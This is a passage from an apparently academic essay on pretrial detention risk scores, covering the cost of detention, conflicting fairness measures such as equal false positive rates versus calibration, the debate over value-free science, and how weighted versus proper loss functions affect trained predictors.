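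The size of the discount matters as much as whether to discount at all. At the median answers and a 2.5% risk, a month of detention breaks even only if the detainee's month counts for one-fortieth of what it would count for anyone else. It is hard to see how an unproved accusation could justify so large a discount.

Credit for time served might justify a smaller discount, since days in pretrial detention can count toward a convicted defendant's sentence. But Ferzan points out in *The Trouble with Time Served* that defendants get nothing if a jury acquits them or the court dismisses the case. These defendants have the strongest complaint about being detained.

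The survey also leaves out some costs of both detention and crime. Yang (2017), in *Toward an Optimal Bail System*, lists five kinds of cost from detention: lost freedom, wrongful convictions, later consequences for the detainee, effects on other people, and the expense of running jails. The survey covers only the first and perhaps part of the third. It also omits the fear that crime causes among people who aren't its direct victims. Stevenson and Mayson don't expect these omissions to change the main result, since they fall on both sides.

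Some evidence on later crime makes detention look worse than their calculations do. In *Evaluating the Costs and Benefits of Pretrial Detention and Release*, Severson, Ferguson and colleagues (2024) quote an estimate for defendants whose release decision could have gone either way. Release raised their chance of a new arrest before the case ended by 13.4 percentage points, but lowered their chance of one afterwards by 15.0 points. If detention mostly postpones arrests, counting only the arrests it prevents during the months in jail overstates its benefit.

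The most serious omission is murder, rape and domestic violence, the crimes a judge is likely to fear most. Stevenson and Mayson left them out because they didn't expect the method to work for such crimes. According to a law school summary of *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, they thought almost anyone would accept a lifetime in jail to avoid being murdered.

But very bad crimes are also rarer. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the violent arrests in the COMPAS group were for murder. A court would then have to impose 4,000 months of jail, or about 333 years, to prevent one murder arrest. So correcting the omission probably doesn't justify detention based on a score alone. It matters more when a judge has specific evidence, such as a threat against a former partner, that raises the probability far above any score's estimate.

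People may also be bad at imagining what jail or an assault is like. Nearly a third of respondents said they or a loved one had been in jail, and about a third said they or a loved one had been the victim of a crime. Their median answers were almost the same as everyone else's. That is reassuring, although having a loved one in jail is different from being jailed oneself.

Bambauer and Roth (2021) independently used the same method as Stevenson and Mayson to judge whether prison sentences were out of proportion to the harm of the crime, and concluded that sentences for some crimes routinely far exceeded that harm. *Choosing Freedom*, which the two pairs wrote together for Inquest, reports one difference between their results. Women in Bambauer and Roth's survey were more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison, whereas Stevenson and Mayson found no significant difference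 by gender. The exact numbers may therefore depend on how researchers ask the question and whom they ask.

Defendants' real choices provide another check. Severson and colleagues cite a study that estimated the value of defendants' lost freedom at about $6,770, based on the bail they were willing to post. But a poor defendant can't post much bail, however much they dread jail. Stevenson and Mayson avoided asking about money because of this same distortion.

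Stevenson has said that a month in jail would have to prevent 30 burglaries to be justified, which assumes that the thirtieth day is as bad as the first. If a short stay is enough to make someone lose their job, much of the harm may come in the first few days. The figure of 40 detentions per offence doesn't need this assumption, because respondents compared an assault directly with a whole month in jail.

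Finally, many people think that the state may never lock up a responsible adult only to prevent a future crime, however the harms and benefits compare. Stevenson and Mayson reply that governments already do so, for example in immigration detention and the civil commitment of people with mental illness. But someone who objects on grounds of rights could accept that the practice is common and still condemn all of it. Long takes the objection more seriously. Needless detention arguably violates a right as well as causing harm, and philosophers haven't agreed on how to weigh a risk of violating someone's rights.

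For most detention based on risk scores, this disagreement makes no practical difference, because the sums and the rights view both favour release. They differ in cases like the 50% chance of an assault within two weeks, where the sums justify detention but a strict view of rights forbids it. A more accurate prediction wouldn't settle which is correct.

### Errors that fall unevenly on two groups

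The calculations so far have counted every false positive as equally bad, whoever suffers it. The dispute over COMPAS was about how the errors fell on black and white defendants. ProPublica complained that COMPAS had flagged 45% of the black defendants with no new arrest but only 23% of the white ones. Among those with a new arrest, it had missed 28% of the black defendants and 48% of the white ones. Northpointe replied that a given score meant the same for both groups.

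Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why both could be right. The explanation uses four quantities. The base rate, p, is the share of a group who have the outcome. Precision, PPV, is the share of flagged people who have it. The miss rate, FNR, is the share of people with the outcome whom the system doesn't flag. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people without the outcome whom it does flag. They are always related in this way:

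FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose that a system has a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 30%:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged, with a new arrest | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged, with no new arrest | 200 | 120 |
| All people with no new arrest | 500 | 700 |
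| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The system is equally precise in both groups and misses the same share of the people who go on to have a new arrest, yet its false positive rate is 40% in one group and 17% in the other. To lower the 40% to 17% without losing precision, it would have to miss 74% of the people in that group who go on to have a new arrest.

The COMPAS data fit this pattern. In the two-year follow-up, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants were arrested again. With the published error rates, the formula gives a precision of about 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants. These figures differ slightly even though the scores were roughly calibrated, because precision also depends on how many people in each group score far above the cut-off.

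The conflict also appears if a system starts with equal error rates. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, made up an example of men and women on parole in which the false positive and miss rates were 40% for both groups. Because half of the women and two-thirds of the men failed on parole, a prediction of failure was wrong 40% of the time for women and 25% for men. Berk and colleagues count at least six kinds of fairness and conclude that, except in trivial cases, no system can satisfy all of them.

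### Why the data can't choose a fairness measure

A judge looking at a flag wants to know how often such flags are right, which is the precision. A defendant who would have stayed out of trouble may ask how often the system flags people like them, which is the false positive rate. Both can be calculated from the same table, but we couldn't tell from a larger table or a better model whose question should take priority. Chouldechova makes a similar point in calling fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

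Chouldechova also gives a reason to care about false positive rates. If a flag leads to a harsher penalty, the average difference in penalty between two groups of people with no new arrest is the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in their false positive rates. If every flag in Broward County had meant 30 days in jail, defendants with no new arrest would have spent an average of 13.5 days in jail if they were Black and 6.9 days if they were white. Longer criminal records don't fully explain the gap in false positive rates, because Chouldechova still found it among people with few prior offences who were charged with minor ones.

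Equalising false positive rates across races has a drawback that the detention rule helps to explain. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that using the same cut-off for everyone gives the best balance of crimes prevented and people jailed, if all detentions are equally harmful to each other and all violent crimes are equally harmful to each other. Equal false positive rates generally require a different cut-off for each race, for example 20% for black defendants and 10% for white defendants. Under the detention rule, those cut-offs imply that detaining a black defendant does a fifth as much harm as a violent crime, while detaining a white defendant does a tenth as much.

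That view may be right if jail does more harm to black defendants and their families, but anyone who holds it should say so and give evidence of the harm. A county that picked the two cut-offs only to equalise the false positive rates would be adopting the view without that evidence.

### Long's case against equal false positive rates

Long argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. The main example is a teacher who grades papers from two sections of a course. Each paper deserves either an A or a B. In both sections, 80% of the Bs the teacher gives are correct. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A, and the teacher wrongly gives 2 of them a B, a false positive rate of 10%. Section 2 has 10 papers that deserve an A, and the teacher wrongly gives 4 of them a B, a rate of 40%.

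A student in Section 2 named Filbert, who deserved an A and got a B, complains that his section put him at four times the risk of a wrong grade. Long replies that the same teacher would have read the same paper in the same way in Section 1, so Filbert has no reason to wish he had been there. The general argument has three premises:

1. A higher false positive rate in one group gives its members no reason to prefer belonging to another group.
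2. If a difference between groups gives nobody such a reason, nobody can complain that the difference makes the procedure unfair to their group.
3. If nobody can make that complaint, the difference is not enough to make the procedure unfair to the group.

In a second example, defendants with high COMPAS scores receive a cash payment instead of going to jail. Equalising the false positive rates would then require a higher cut-off for black defendants, which would deny some of them money that white defendants with the same risk would receive. If unequal rates were unfair in themselves, there would be some reason of fairness to do this, but Long thinks there is plainly none.

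Long would judge a procedure by its cut-offs and its calibration. If errors do the same harm to everyone, the cut-off should be the same for everyone and the scores should be calibrated, since overstating a group's risk has the same effect as lowering its cut-off. If errors harm one group more, different cut-offs may be right because of that harm, not because of the groups' base rates. Long also accepts that a high false positive rate can itself do damage, for instance when a neighbourhood loses many harmless people to jail at once.

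The argument seems right about the grades but is less secure for defendants. Filbert's paper would be the same in either section, whereas a defendant's criminal record might have been different in another group. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely, a person who lives there can be arrested more often than someone elsewhere who behaves the same way, and so get a higher score. That person has a reason to prefer a less closely watched neighbourhood, contrary to the first premise.

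Pollanen models a related case in which two groups commit violent crimes at the same rate, but the harmless members of one have more recorded risk factors because the police watch them more. Any system that adds up those factors will wrongly flag more people in that group, and the best precision it can reach for them will be lower. The model is simplified, and the gap could narrow if closer policing also adds to the records of people who do go on to offend.

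Long answers that such a score is miscalibrated as a measure of crime, even if it is calibrated for arrests, and that the score should be corrected. That is a good answer when someone can measure the distortion, but with undetected crime, usually nobody can. A gap in false positive rates is then still a reason to investigate the records, although it isn't enough to determine how much of the gap comes from policing and how much from differences in offending.

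## Does reporting a probability keep values out of the prediction?

The calculations so far were about how to act on a given probability. Modellers who report only the probability and leave the cut-off to the court seem to have made no value judgement.

Philosophers of science have argued over a version of this idea since the 1950s. Under the value-free ideal, as under Weber's demand for value-freedom, moral and political values may guide what scientists study but not what they conclude from the evidence. The main argument against it starts from inductive risk, the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim.

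### Rudner's argument

Critics of value-free science used to point out that scientists choose their problems and have prejudices like everyone else. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, found these arguments too weak. Defenders could reply that the choice of a problem comes before the science starts, and that a perfect scientist would keep prejudice out of the laboratory. Rudner wanted to show that even the perfect scientist needs values, because they are part of the method. The argument goes like this:

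1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
4. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgements.

Rudner argues that we would want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. We can use the clinic's cut-off formula to put numbers on this. If wrongly calling the drug safe is 999 times as bad as wrongly calling it dangerous, a scientist should accept that it is safe only if the probability is at least 99.9%. If wrongly passing the buckles is nine times as bad as wrongly scrapping them, 90% is enough. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted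 to be that the first atomic explosion wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson imagines a machine-learning program that recognises human shapes. An accuracy of 75% would be tolerable if the program switched on office lights, but not if a self-driving car relied on it to avoid hitting pedestrians.

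### Jeffrey's reply

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses, but should report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do.

Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. Suppose tests make it 99.5% probable that the batch is safe. A doctor inoculating children might insist on 99.9%, while a vet inoculating pet monkeys might settle for 99%. The scientist would be wrong for the doctor's purposes to accept the batch as safe, and wrong for the vet's to reject it. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't help, because the vet then throws away usable vaccine. If the scientist reports the 99.5% probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each decide correctly.

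This reply seems to work well for risk scores. Johnson notes that a judge might use a COMPAS score to decide who gets bail or who gets help to avoid reoffending. A modeller who calls a 30% risk "high" sets one standard for both decisions, even though a mistaken offer of help does far less harm than a mistaken detention.

Jeffrey admitted that the view had serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how probable a hypothesis is on given evidence, and it doesn't resemble actual science, since physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability. These difficulties are less serious for predictive systems, because many of them routinely produce probabilities, which anyone with enough records can check against what happened.

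### Is settling on a number already a decision?

Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists can simply report probabilities. He argued that a scientist who determines that a probability is 30% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 30%. This hypothesis could also be wrong, so the scientist again has to decide how much evidence is enough. Jeffrey answered that accepting hypotheses is not the scientist's job, even when they are about probabilities. But he also counted Rudner's objection among the most serious to this view, and acknowledged that such difficulties might be fatal to it.

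Who is right depends partly on what it means to accept a claim. Being fairly sure that it will rain is different from accepting a claim about exactly how sure one is. Some defenders of the value-free ideal therefore say that a probability just reflects the evidence, without anyone having to accept a claim that might be wrong. Critics reply that real scientists don't have exact degrees of belief that they revise by the rules of probability. Johnson suggests that the defence may work better for machine learning than for scientists, because a computer can come closer to following those rules.

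But the computer can do so only after people have chosen a model. Johnson cites Daniel Steel's point that any complex analysis of this kind requires choosing a type of probability distribution, and Wendy Parker and Eric Winsberg's argument that early modelling decisions compound as the work goes on. Jeffrey noted a similar problem in a footnote. In the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's theory, the probability of a hypothesis follows from the evidence by logic alone, but only once someone has picked a rule for getting from evidence to probabilities, a choice Carnap called a practical decision.

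Rudner's objection is more convincing about what people publish than about what they believe. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, completes it by distinguishing private from public decisions. A modeller can privately be unsure whether a risk is nearer 25% or 35%, but installing a tool that prints "30%" in every courtroom in a state is an act, and the modeller has to decide whether the figure is good enough for that use.

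### Choices made before the number

Heather Douglas, the philosopher who did most to revive Rudner's argument, extended it from the final conclusion to the choices researchers make along the way. The best-known example is research on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer. In Betz's summary (*In defence of the value free ideal*, 2013), toxicologists must set a level of statistical significance and decide how to interpret ambiguous data. They must also choose between a model in which doses below some threshold are harmless and one in which any dose adds some risk. Each choice can raise the chance of needless regulation or of undetected cancers.

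The argument in Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* is also a moral one. The public and officials rely on what scientists tell them, so scientists' errors can do serious harm. Douglas thinks scientists have the same duty as anyone else to consider the harm their mistakes might do.

Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, applies this reasoning to tools that predict reoffending. Their designers have to make trade-offs that reflect values, and these trade-offs often have large effects on people's lives and sometimes affect some groups more than others. Biddle concludes that such tools are value-laden in much the same way as human decisions. That seems right about many design choices, but some don't need a moral judgement, such as choosing between two versions of a tool that cost the same and use the same facts when one predicts better for everyone.

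Johnson goes further and argues that even a superhuman engineer, free of commercial pressure and self-interest, would need values to infer anything from data. The argument has four steps.

1. Any set of past cases is consistent with indefinitely many predictions about new ones.
2. The engineer therefore needs assumptions that the data don't supply, for example about the ways in which the future will resemble the past.
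3. Defenders of the value-free ideal say that these assumptions can come from values that concern only truth, such as accuracy, simplicity and consistency with what we already know.
4. But such values conflict with others that may be just as reasonable, and choosing among them depends on the purpose of the work and on the society it takes place in.

For the fourth step, Johnson draws on the philosopher Helen Longino, whose rival list of values for choosing theories includes novelty in place of consistency with accepted theories, and attention to differences in place of simplicity. Johnson illustrates the danger of simplicity with the sleeping pill Ambien. American regulators approved it in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women, although the two sexes process it differently. Twenty years later, researchers found that women had been taking nearly twice as much as they should,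 and that many were still impaired when they drove the next morning.

The first two steps are hard to deny, but the example doesn't quite establish the fourth. The Ambien dose rested on a false assumption about women's bodies, and a researcher with no political aims could have discovered the mistake. Values help explain why nobody looked for so long, and they give a reason to look. Nobody has time to check a drug or a risk score for every possible group, so even an ideal engineer would need some view about whose errors matter, though one with unlimited time and data might not.

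### A standard that belongs to science

Isaac Levi disagreed with both Rudner and Jeffrey. In *Must the scientist make value judgements?* (1960, reprinted 1984), he argues that scientists accept hypotheses and can do so without consulting their moral values. They do need a minimum probability for acceptance, but *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance* (Audi, 1982) explains that Levi denied this minimum has to come from the values of the investigator or a client. It could come from the rules of scientific inference, and a scientist who has committed to those rules needs no further value judgements.

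Audi defends a similar position by separating whether a hypothesis is scientifically acceptable from whether it is reasonable to act on it. A chemist could accept that a drug is not toxic, yet keep testing it and oppose its general use because a mistake would be so serious.

This may describe a chemist well, but it is less helpful for predictions about individuals. Audi mentions the lottery paradox, which affects any rule for accepting whatever is probable enough. Suppose the minimum is 95%, and each of 1,000 defendants has a 97% chance of not being arrested for a violent felony before trial. Under the rule, we would accept that each defendant will not be arrested for one, even though we expect about 30 of them to be. Jeffrey's advice to report 97% and accept nothing avoids the problem.

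In *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) give the most thorough recent defence of purely scientific standards. They argue that the inductive risk argument proves only that scientists can be wrong, which everyone already accepted, and that fallible people can still set standards of evidence for reasons related to evidence. They also think that using social values would make matters worse by encouraging wishful thinking and adding disagreements that are harder to resolve than scientific ones.

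Their warning applies to risk scores. A firm that raised all its estimates slightly because missed crimes are so terrible would be deciding how to weigh errors on the court's behalf, without the court knowing. But their defence suits established science better than it suits courts. They acknowledge a narrower version of the inductive risk argument, limited to cases where the practical effects are foreseeable and waiting is undesirable, and they see it as a difficulty for policy advice and possibly for hurried research. A judge who has to rule within a day or two of an arrest is in that situation.

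### Hedging and rounding

Betz defends the value-free ideal differently, by arguing that advisers don't have to give unqualified answers. When the evidence is weak, they can report a range, show the results of several models, or say what follows if one accepts a certain error rate. Jeffrey wanted scientists to report a probability, but Betz allows them to say that they can't give one. He defends the ideal on democratic grounds, because if experts' values shape their findings, a handful of experts end up setting goals that elected institutions should set.

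Douglas had anticipated this defence, arguing that an adviser who reports an uncertainty must still decide that the report is accurate enough, and that "the judgment that some uncertainty is not important is always a moral judgment". Betz replies that advisers can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as the claim that plutonium is toxic, which officials rightly take for granted, or at the extreme say that they don't know. The model for this is the guidance for authors from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. It distinguishes six levels of understanding, from processes that scientists barely understand to those for which they can give a full probability distribution, and suggests a kind of statement for each.

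A hedged risk score might read: "Between 21% and 39% of people like this defendant have a new arrest, if this county resembles the one that supplied the data." Reporting this is more honest than reporting "30%", but a statement hedged until it is beyond doubt may be too weak to help a judge who has to decide that afternoon. Betz agrees that researchers should study whether value-free advice causes harm, but says that critics have offered no detailed evidence that it does. Betz's test also seems to require a value judgement, since someone has to decide how much doubt is reasonable when a person's liberty depends on the answer.

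Nobody can list every assumption behind a score, so modellers also need a way to choose which ones to mention. *To hedge or not to hedge*, an article that builds on Betz's work, proposes that advisers should hedge when a claim depends on standards of evaluation that people don't widely share. By that test, a county needn't hedge its arithmetic, but it should tell judges if its tool treats a file staff couldn't find as a clean record, because many people would object to that.

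Steele argues that science advisers must make value judgements for deep-seated practical reasons, starting with the form in which they have to communicate their results. Suppose an adviser thinks a risk is somewhere between 15% and 30%, but the official form offers only "below 20%" and "20% or above". Either box could be wrong, so the adviser has to consider which mistake would do more harm. Risk tools also round their results, to six scores in the PSA and ten in COMPAS. This rounding is easier to avoid because software can print a range as easily as a single digit, so a supplier that prints only the digit has chosen to round.

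### Sorting the choices behind one score

Suppose a county builds its own tool to report each defendant's chance of being arrested again before trial. It has already chosen arrest as the outcome to predict, and it makes sure the final probabilities are calibrated.

Calibration makes some of the modellers' choices harmless. They may have labelled certain scores "high risk" or put the scores on a scale from 1 to 10. They may also have weighted arrests more heavily than non-arrests during training, which tends to raise the raw scores. Once they have converted the scores into calibrated probabilities, the court can ignore the labels and apply its own cut-off, so Jeffrey's reply works for all of these choices.

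Missing data is a different matter. Imagine 1,000 defendants with no convictions on file. For 800 of them the file is complete, and 10% will have a new arrest. For the other 200, staff couldn't get records from another state, and 30% will have one. The modellers could treat the missing records in three ways:

| Treatment of the missing records | Probability for the 800 | Probability for the 200 | People at or above a 12% cut-off |
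|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as clean | 14% | 14% | 1,000 |
| Give them their own category | 10% | 30% | 200 |
| Leave those people out of the training data | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The tools in the top two rows are perfectly calibrated for the whole group, and the one in the bottom row is calibrated for people with complete files. The court's cut-off is always 12%, but depending on the row, the tool flags everyone, a fifth of them or nobody. Giving the missing records their own category predicts best. It also raises people's scores because an office in another state didn't answer a request, which a county could reasonably think is unfair.

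The choice of features, the facts a tool uses about each person, raises the same problem. Among people who now share a 30% score, adding age would raise the scores of younger people and lower those of older people. Both versions could be calibrated. The version with age might be more accurate, but that wouldn't settle whether the state may jail people partly because they are young.

Calibration also holds only for a reference population, the people whose records the modellers used to check it. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) give the standard conditions under which a test result carries over to new cases: the test cases must be independent of the model, sampled independently from the same population as the new cases, and sufficiently numerous. A tool that is calibrated for a whole state can therefore be miscalibrated for one county, or for women. Johnson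 cites ProPublica's finding that women were 19.4% more likely than otherwise similar men to get a higher COMPAS score, although women offend less overall.

Checking each group separately is the obvious remedy, but the groups soon become too small to check reliably. Dividing Pennington County's 4,570 cases by six scores, two sexes and five age bands would leave an average of 76 cases per group. Someone has to choose which groups to check, and fairness to those groups is a better basis for that choice than convenience.

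The modellers also have to decide when to stop collecting evidence. If 30% of the people with a certain score have a new arrest, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / n), where n is the number of cases. The margin is 9 percentage points either way with 100 cases, 4.5 with 400, and just over 2 with 1,600. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, and until the county has them, its judges must work without the tool. A margin of 9 points might be acceptable for sending reminders but not for detention.

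Rudner's answer to Jeffrey is correct here. A judge can see how uncertain the estimate is when the margin of error is printed next to the score, but the county still had to decide that the tool was ready to use, and that decision depends on how bad the errors would be. Even Uygun Tunç and Tunç observe that larger samples would have cost much more in the dioxin research, and that such costs might lead researchers or funders to settle a question by value judgement instead of evidence.

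### How much of Jeffrey's reply survives

Jeffrey was right about the last step, the choice of a cut-off. A calibrated probability leaves that choice to the people who will act on it, while a verbal label or a yes-or-no flag makes it harder for them to choose. This is a good reason to prefer tools that report probabilities. Johnson is right that many machine-learning programs go on to classify people or act on the result. Jeffrey's reply doesn't work for those programs, but it can work for a tool that only informs a judge.

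If the reply means that the number itself is free of values, it is wrong. Two tools can both be calibrated and still give the same defendant 10% and 14%, because their designers treated a missing file differently. Still, the values in the county's pipeline affect which facts it uses, which groups it checks and how much evidence it pays for. None of them gives a modeller a reason to report 30% when the evidence points to 20%. This fits Stamenkovic's argument in *Straightening the 'value-laden turn'* (2024) for minimising the influence of values from outside science when scientists accept or reject claims, without expecting to remove it. It also fits Hoyningen-Huene's argument in *Objectivity, value-free science, and inductive risk* (2023) that values entering through inductive risk don't damage objectivity.

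Modellers could also extend Jeffrey's underlying idea, that scientists should return value judgements to the people entitled to make them. They could show county officials the table of missing records and ask which row they want. They can't do this for every choice, since a project may involve hundreds, but they can do it for those that change who gets flagged. Rudner similarly wanted scientists to become more objective by "becoming precise about what value judgments are being and might have been made". Johnson would add review by outside ethics boards, like those that already approve research on human subjects.

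## Can a system be trained before anyone has chosen the values?

Jeffrey's advice to report a probability and leave the decision to others assumes that someone can produce the probability first. To train a system, modellers need a loss function, which is a rule for scoring its errors. The computer makes predictions for past cases, scores each error with the loss function, and adjusts the model little by little to reduce the total. If the loss function has to reflect how bad each kind of error is, a hospital must decide that before it has a system, or its supplier will decide instead.

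Suppose a hospital thinks that missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. It could train the system with a loss function that counts errors on patients with pneumonia 99 times as much, then flag everyone who scores at least 50%. Or it could count all errors alike, train the system to give ordinary probabilities, and flag everyone with a probability of at least 1%, the cut-off that follows from the 99-to-1 ratio. If the second design works as well as the first, the hospital can put off the value judgement until the system is trained and change it later without retraining.

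### Rewarding the true probability

The second design needs a loss function that is lowest, on average, when the system reports the true probability. Statisticians call such a loss function a proper scoring rule. A simple one is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the reported probability and what happened, counting an illness as 1 and its absence as 0. Suppose 30% of patients with certain symptoms have pneumonia. The table compares the Brier score with the plain gap, without the squaring:

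| Reported probability | Average squared gap | Average plain gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The squared gap is smallest at 30%, the true figure. The plain gap is smallest at 0%, so a system trained to minimise it would give each of these patients a 0% chance of pneumonia. Another proper scoring rule, the log loss, is the standard choice for systems that sort cases into classes. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the system gave to what happened, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily.

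Weighting the errors makes the log loss improper. If the true probability is q, and cases of pneumonia count w times as much as other cases, the weighted loss is lowest when the system reports

wq / (wq + 1 − q)

With w at 99, the reports look like this:

| True probability | Report that minimises the weighted loss |
|---|---|
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 99.9% |

A weighted report of 50% corresponds to a true probability of 1%, so the hospital's two designs would flag the same patients if the system could learn every probability perfectly. Real systems learn imperfectly, and the loss function affects what they learn.

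### Pneumonia at 99 to 1

Many engineers assume that a system trained with the user's weighting of errors will perform best under that weighting. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested this on chest X-rays. They trained a neural network five times with pneumonia weighted 99 to 1 and five times with no weights. They used the formula above to convert the unweighted network's predictions into weighted ones, then compared both sets of predictions by their weighted loss on X-rays not used in training.

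The test seems to favour the weighted network, which had trained on exactly that loss. But the unweighted network's loss was 7.0% lower on average, and its worst run beat the weighted network's best. Autor and colleagues repeated the comparison for three other conditions visible on X-rays, and for a different kind of network on CIFAR, a standard benchmark of small labelled photographs:

| Class with the extra weight | Reduction in weighted loss from training without weights | Improvement in the final classifications |
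|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Collapsed lung | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Enlarged heart | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Infiltration (a hazy patch on the lung) | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Cats, among 10 kinds of image | 27.3% | 0.1% |
| Maple trees, among 100 kinds | 15.4% | 0.9% |

The last column matters most to a hospital, and half of the gains there are close to zero, because a better probability changes a classification only if it moves a case across the cut-off. So the experiment gives hospitals a reason to stop assuming that weighted training is better, but it doesn't show that weighting usually does patients much harm. How bad each kind of error is still has to be taken into account at some stage. When Autor and colleagues left this out of both the training and the final step, the results were worse than with weighted training.

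Their explanation is that a loss function determines both what the system reports, given what it has learned, and how much it gains by learning more. Weighting the loss has the right effect on what the system reports, since a doctor who fears missing pneumonia should call back even patients with a low probability of it. But it can weaken the reward for learning.

For example, suppose half of a group of patients have pneumonia, and some detail in the X-ray would divide the group into equal halves with probabilities of pneumonia of 10% and 90%. Learning to use this detail would cut a system's loss by 53% under the ordinary log loss, but by only 31% under the 99-to-1 loss, because the system could already do fairly well without it by reporting 99% for everyone. Training favours whatever reduces the loss fastest, so it puts less pressure on the weighted system to learn the detail.

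This doesn't hold at every probability. Autor and colleagues note that weighting increases the reward for learning at the extremes, and suggest that it might therefore help when the early stages of learning are very easy. The hospital's 1% cut-off is close to one of those extremes, so the hospital can't choose a design from the theory alone.

### When it is safe to wait

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, the economist Joshua Gans and two colleagues separated prediction from deciding what each outcome is worth. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) asks when modellers can safely keep the two apart during training. His main result, a separation theorem, applies to outcomes that either happen or don't. Under certain conditions, a system trained without information about how much each kind of error matters to the user is at least as good as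 one trained with it, however the user later weighs those errors.

1. An informative system spreads its probabilities widely, while an uninformative one gives everyone something close to the average.
2. Learning to spread them has a price, because data, computing time and the size of the model are limited. Training stops where a further reduction in the loss is no longer worth that price.
3. If weighting lowers the reward for each increase in information, training stops earlier, and the probabilities end up closer to the average.
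4. Someone who makes the best use of the probabilities never loses by having more informative ones, whatever their error costs.

Suppose the unweighted system divides 100 patients into 50 with a 10% risk and 50 with a 50% risk, and the hospital's cut-off is 40%, meaning a miss is one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. The hospital calls back the second group. It misses 5 ill patients and calls back 25 healthy ones unnecessarily, which together are as bad as about 22 misses. Now suppose a weighted system mixes the groups, so that its scores can at best separate 50 patients with a 25% risk from 50 with a 35% risk. Nobody reaches 40%, so the hospital calls back nobody and misses all 30 ill patients. Changing the cut-off can't fix this, because the scores no longer show which patients had the 50% risk.

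The third step depends on a condition that Gans calls the diminishing value of information: weighting must never raise the reward for learning, at any probability. For the weighted log loss, the condition holds everywhere only if neither weight is above 1. The same error costs can pass or fail, depending on how the modellers scale the weights:

| Weight on pneumonia | Weight on no pneumonia | Where the condition fails |
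|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/99 | Nowhere |
| 1.98 | 0.02 | Below a probability of 1% |
| 99 | 1 | At every probability |

All three rows treat a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The overall size of the weights matters because training usually also penalises complicated models. Larger weights make prediction errors count for more relative to that penalty, so the system gains more by learning. Gans accepts that weighting could then make a system more informative. The theorem also assumes that the weighted and unweighted systems can be ranked from less to more informative, which may not be true if each is better at different distinctions.

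Modellers who leave out how much each kind of error matters to the user must still choose a proper scoring rule. Gans shows that the log loss encourages more informative predictions than the Brier score if the scale and the difficulty of learning stay fixed. Modellers make this choice before the system produces a probability, but it is much less troubling than a hidden 99-to-1 weight because both rules reward the true probability.

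### When users can't find the right cut-off

The theorem also assumes that users can turn a probability into the best decision without effort. Gans points to a 2023 experiment in which radiologists received probabilities from an AI system and learned that these were well calibrated. Many still overrode confident predictions with their own less accurate judgements.

Gans therefore adds a cost of attention, which rises with the amount of information the user has to take in. A user can pay that cost or ignore the system and rely on the average risk. Let ΔI be the value lost because the weighted system is less informative, and ΔM the amount of information that its users no longer have to process. If people use both systems, weighted training is better when the cost of attention per unit of information is above

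ΔI / ΔM

A less informative system can also be better if busy users would ignore a more informative one. A doctor with a minute per patient might do more good with a crude warning than with a precise probability.

But this reversal assumes that the user has to work with whatever the system displays. The designers could train the system on ordinary probabilities, have the hospital set the cut-off, and show the doctor only the resulting recommendation. Gans makes the same point, which seems to remove most of the case for weighted training. The doctor gets a simple display, and the hospital can still see the cut-off and change it. If the supplier had instead weighted the errors in the loss function, the hospital might not know that anyone had chosen the weights.

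### One predictor for many error costs

Computer scientists have also asked whether a single system can serve different users when the modellers don't know how bad each kind of error would be for each user. A disease forecast, for example, might inform one person deciding whether to go for a walk and another deciding whether to work in a nursing home. Calibration isn't enough, since a system can be calibrated while giving everyone the same probability.

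Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, defined what such a system would have to achieve. An omnipredictor is a predictor p that satisfies the following condition for every loss function ℓ on some long list:

average of ℓ(k(p(x)), y) ≤ lowest average of ℓ(h(x), y) for any h in H, plus ε

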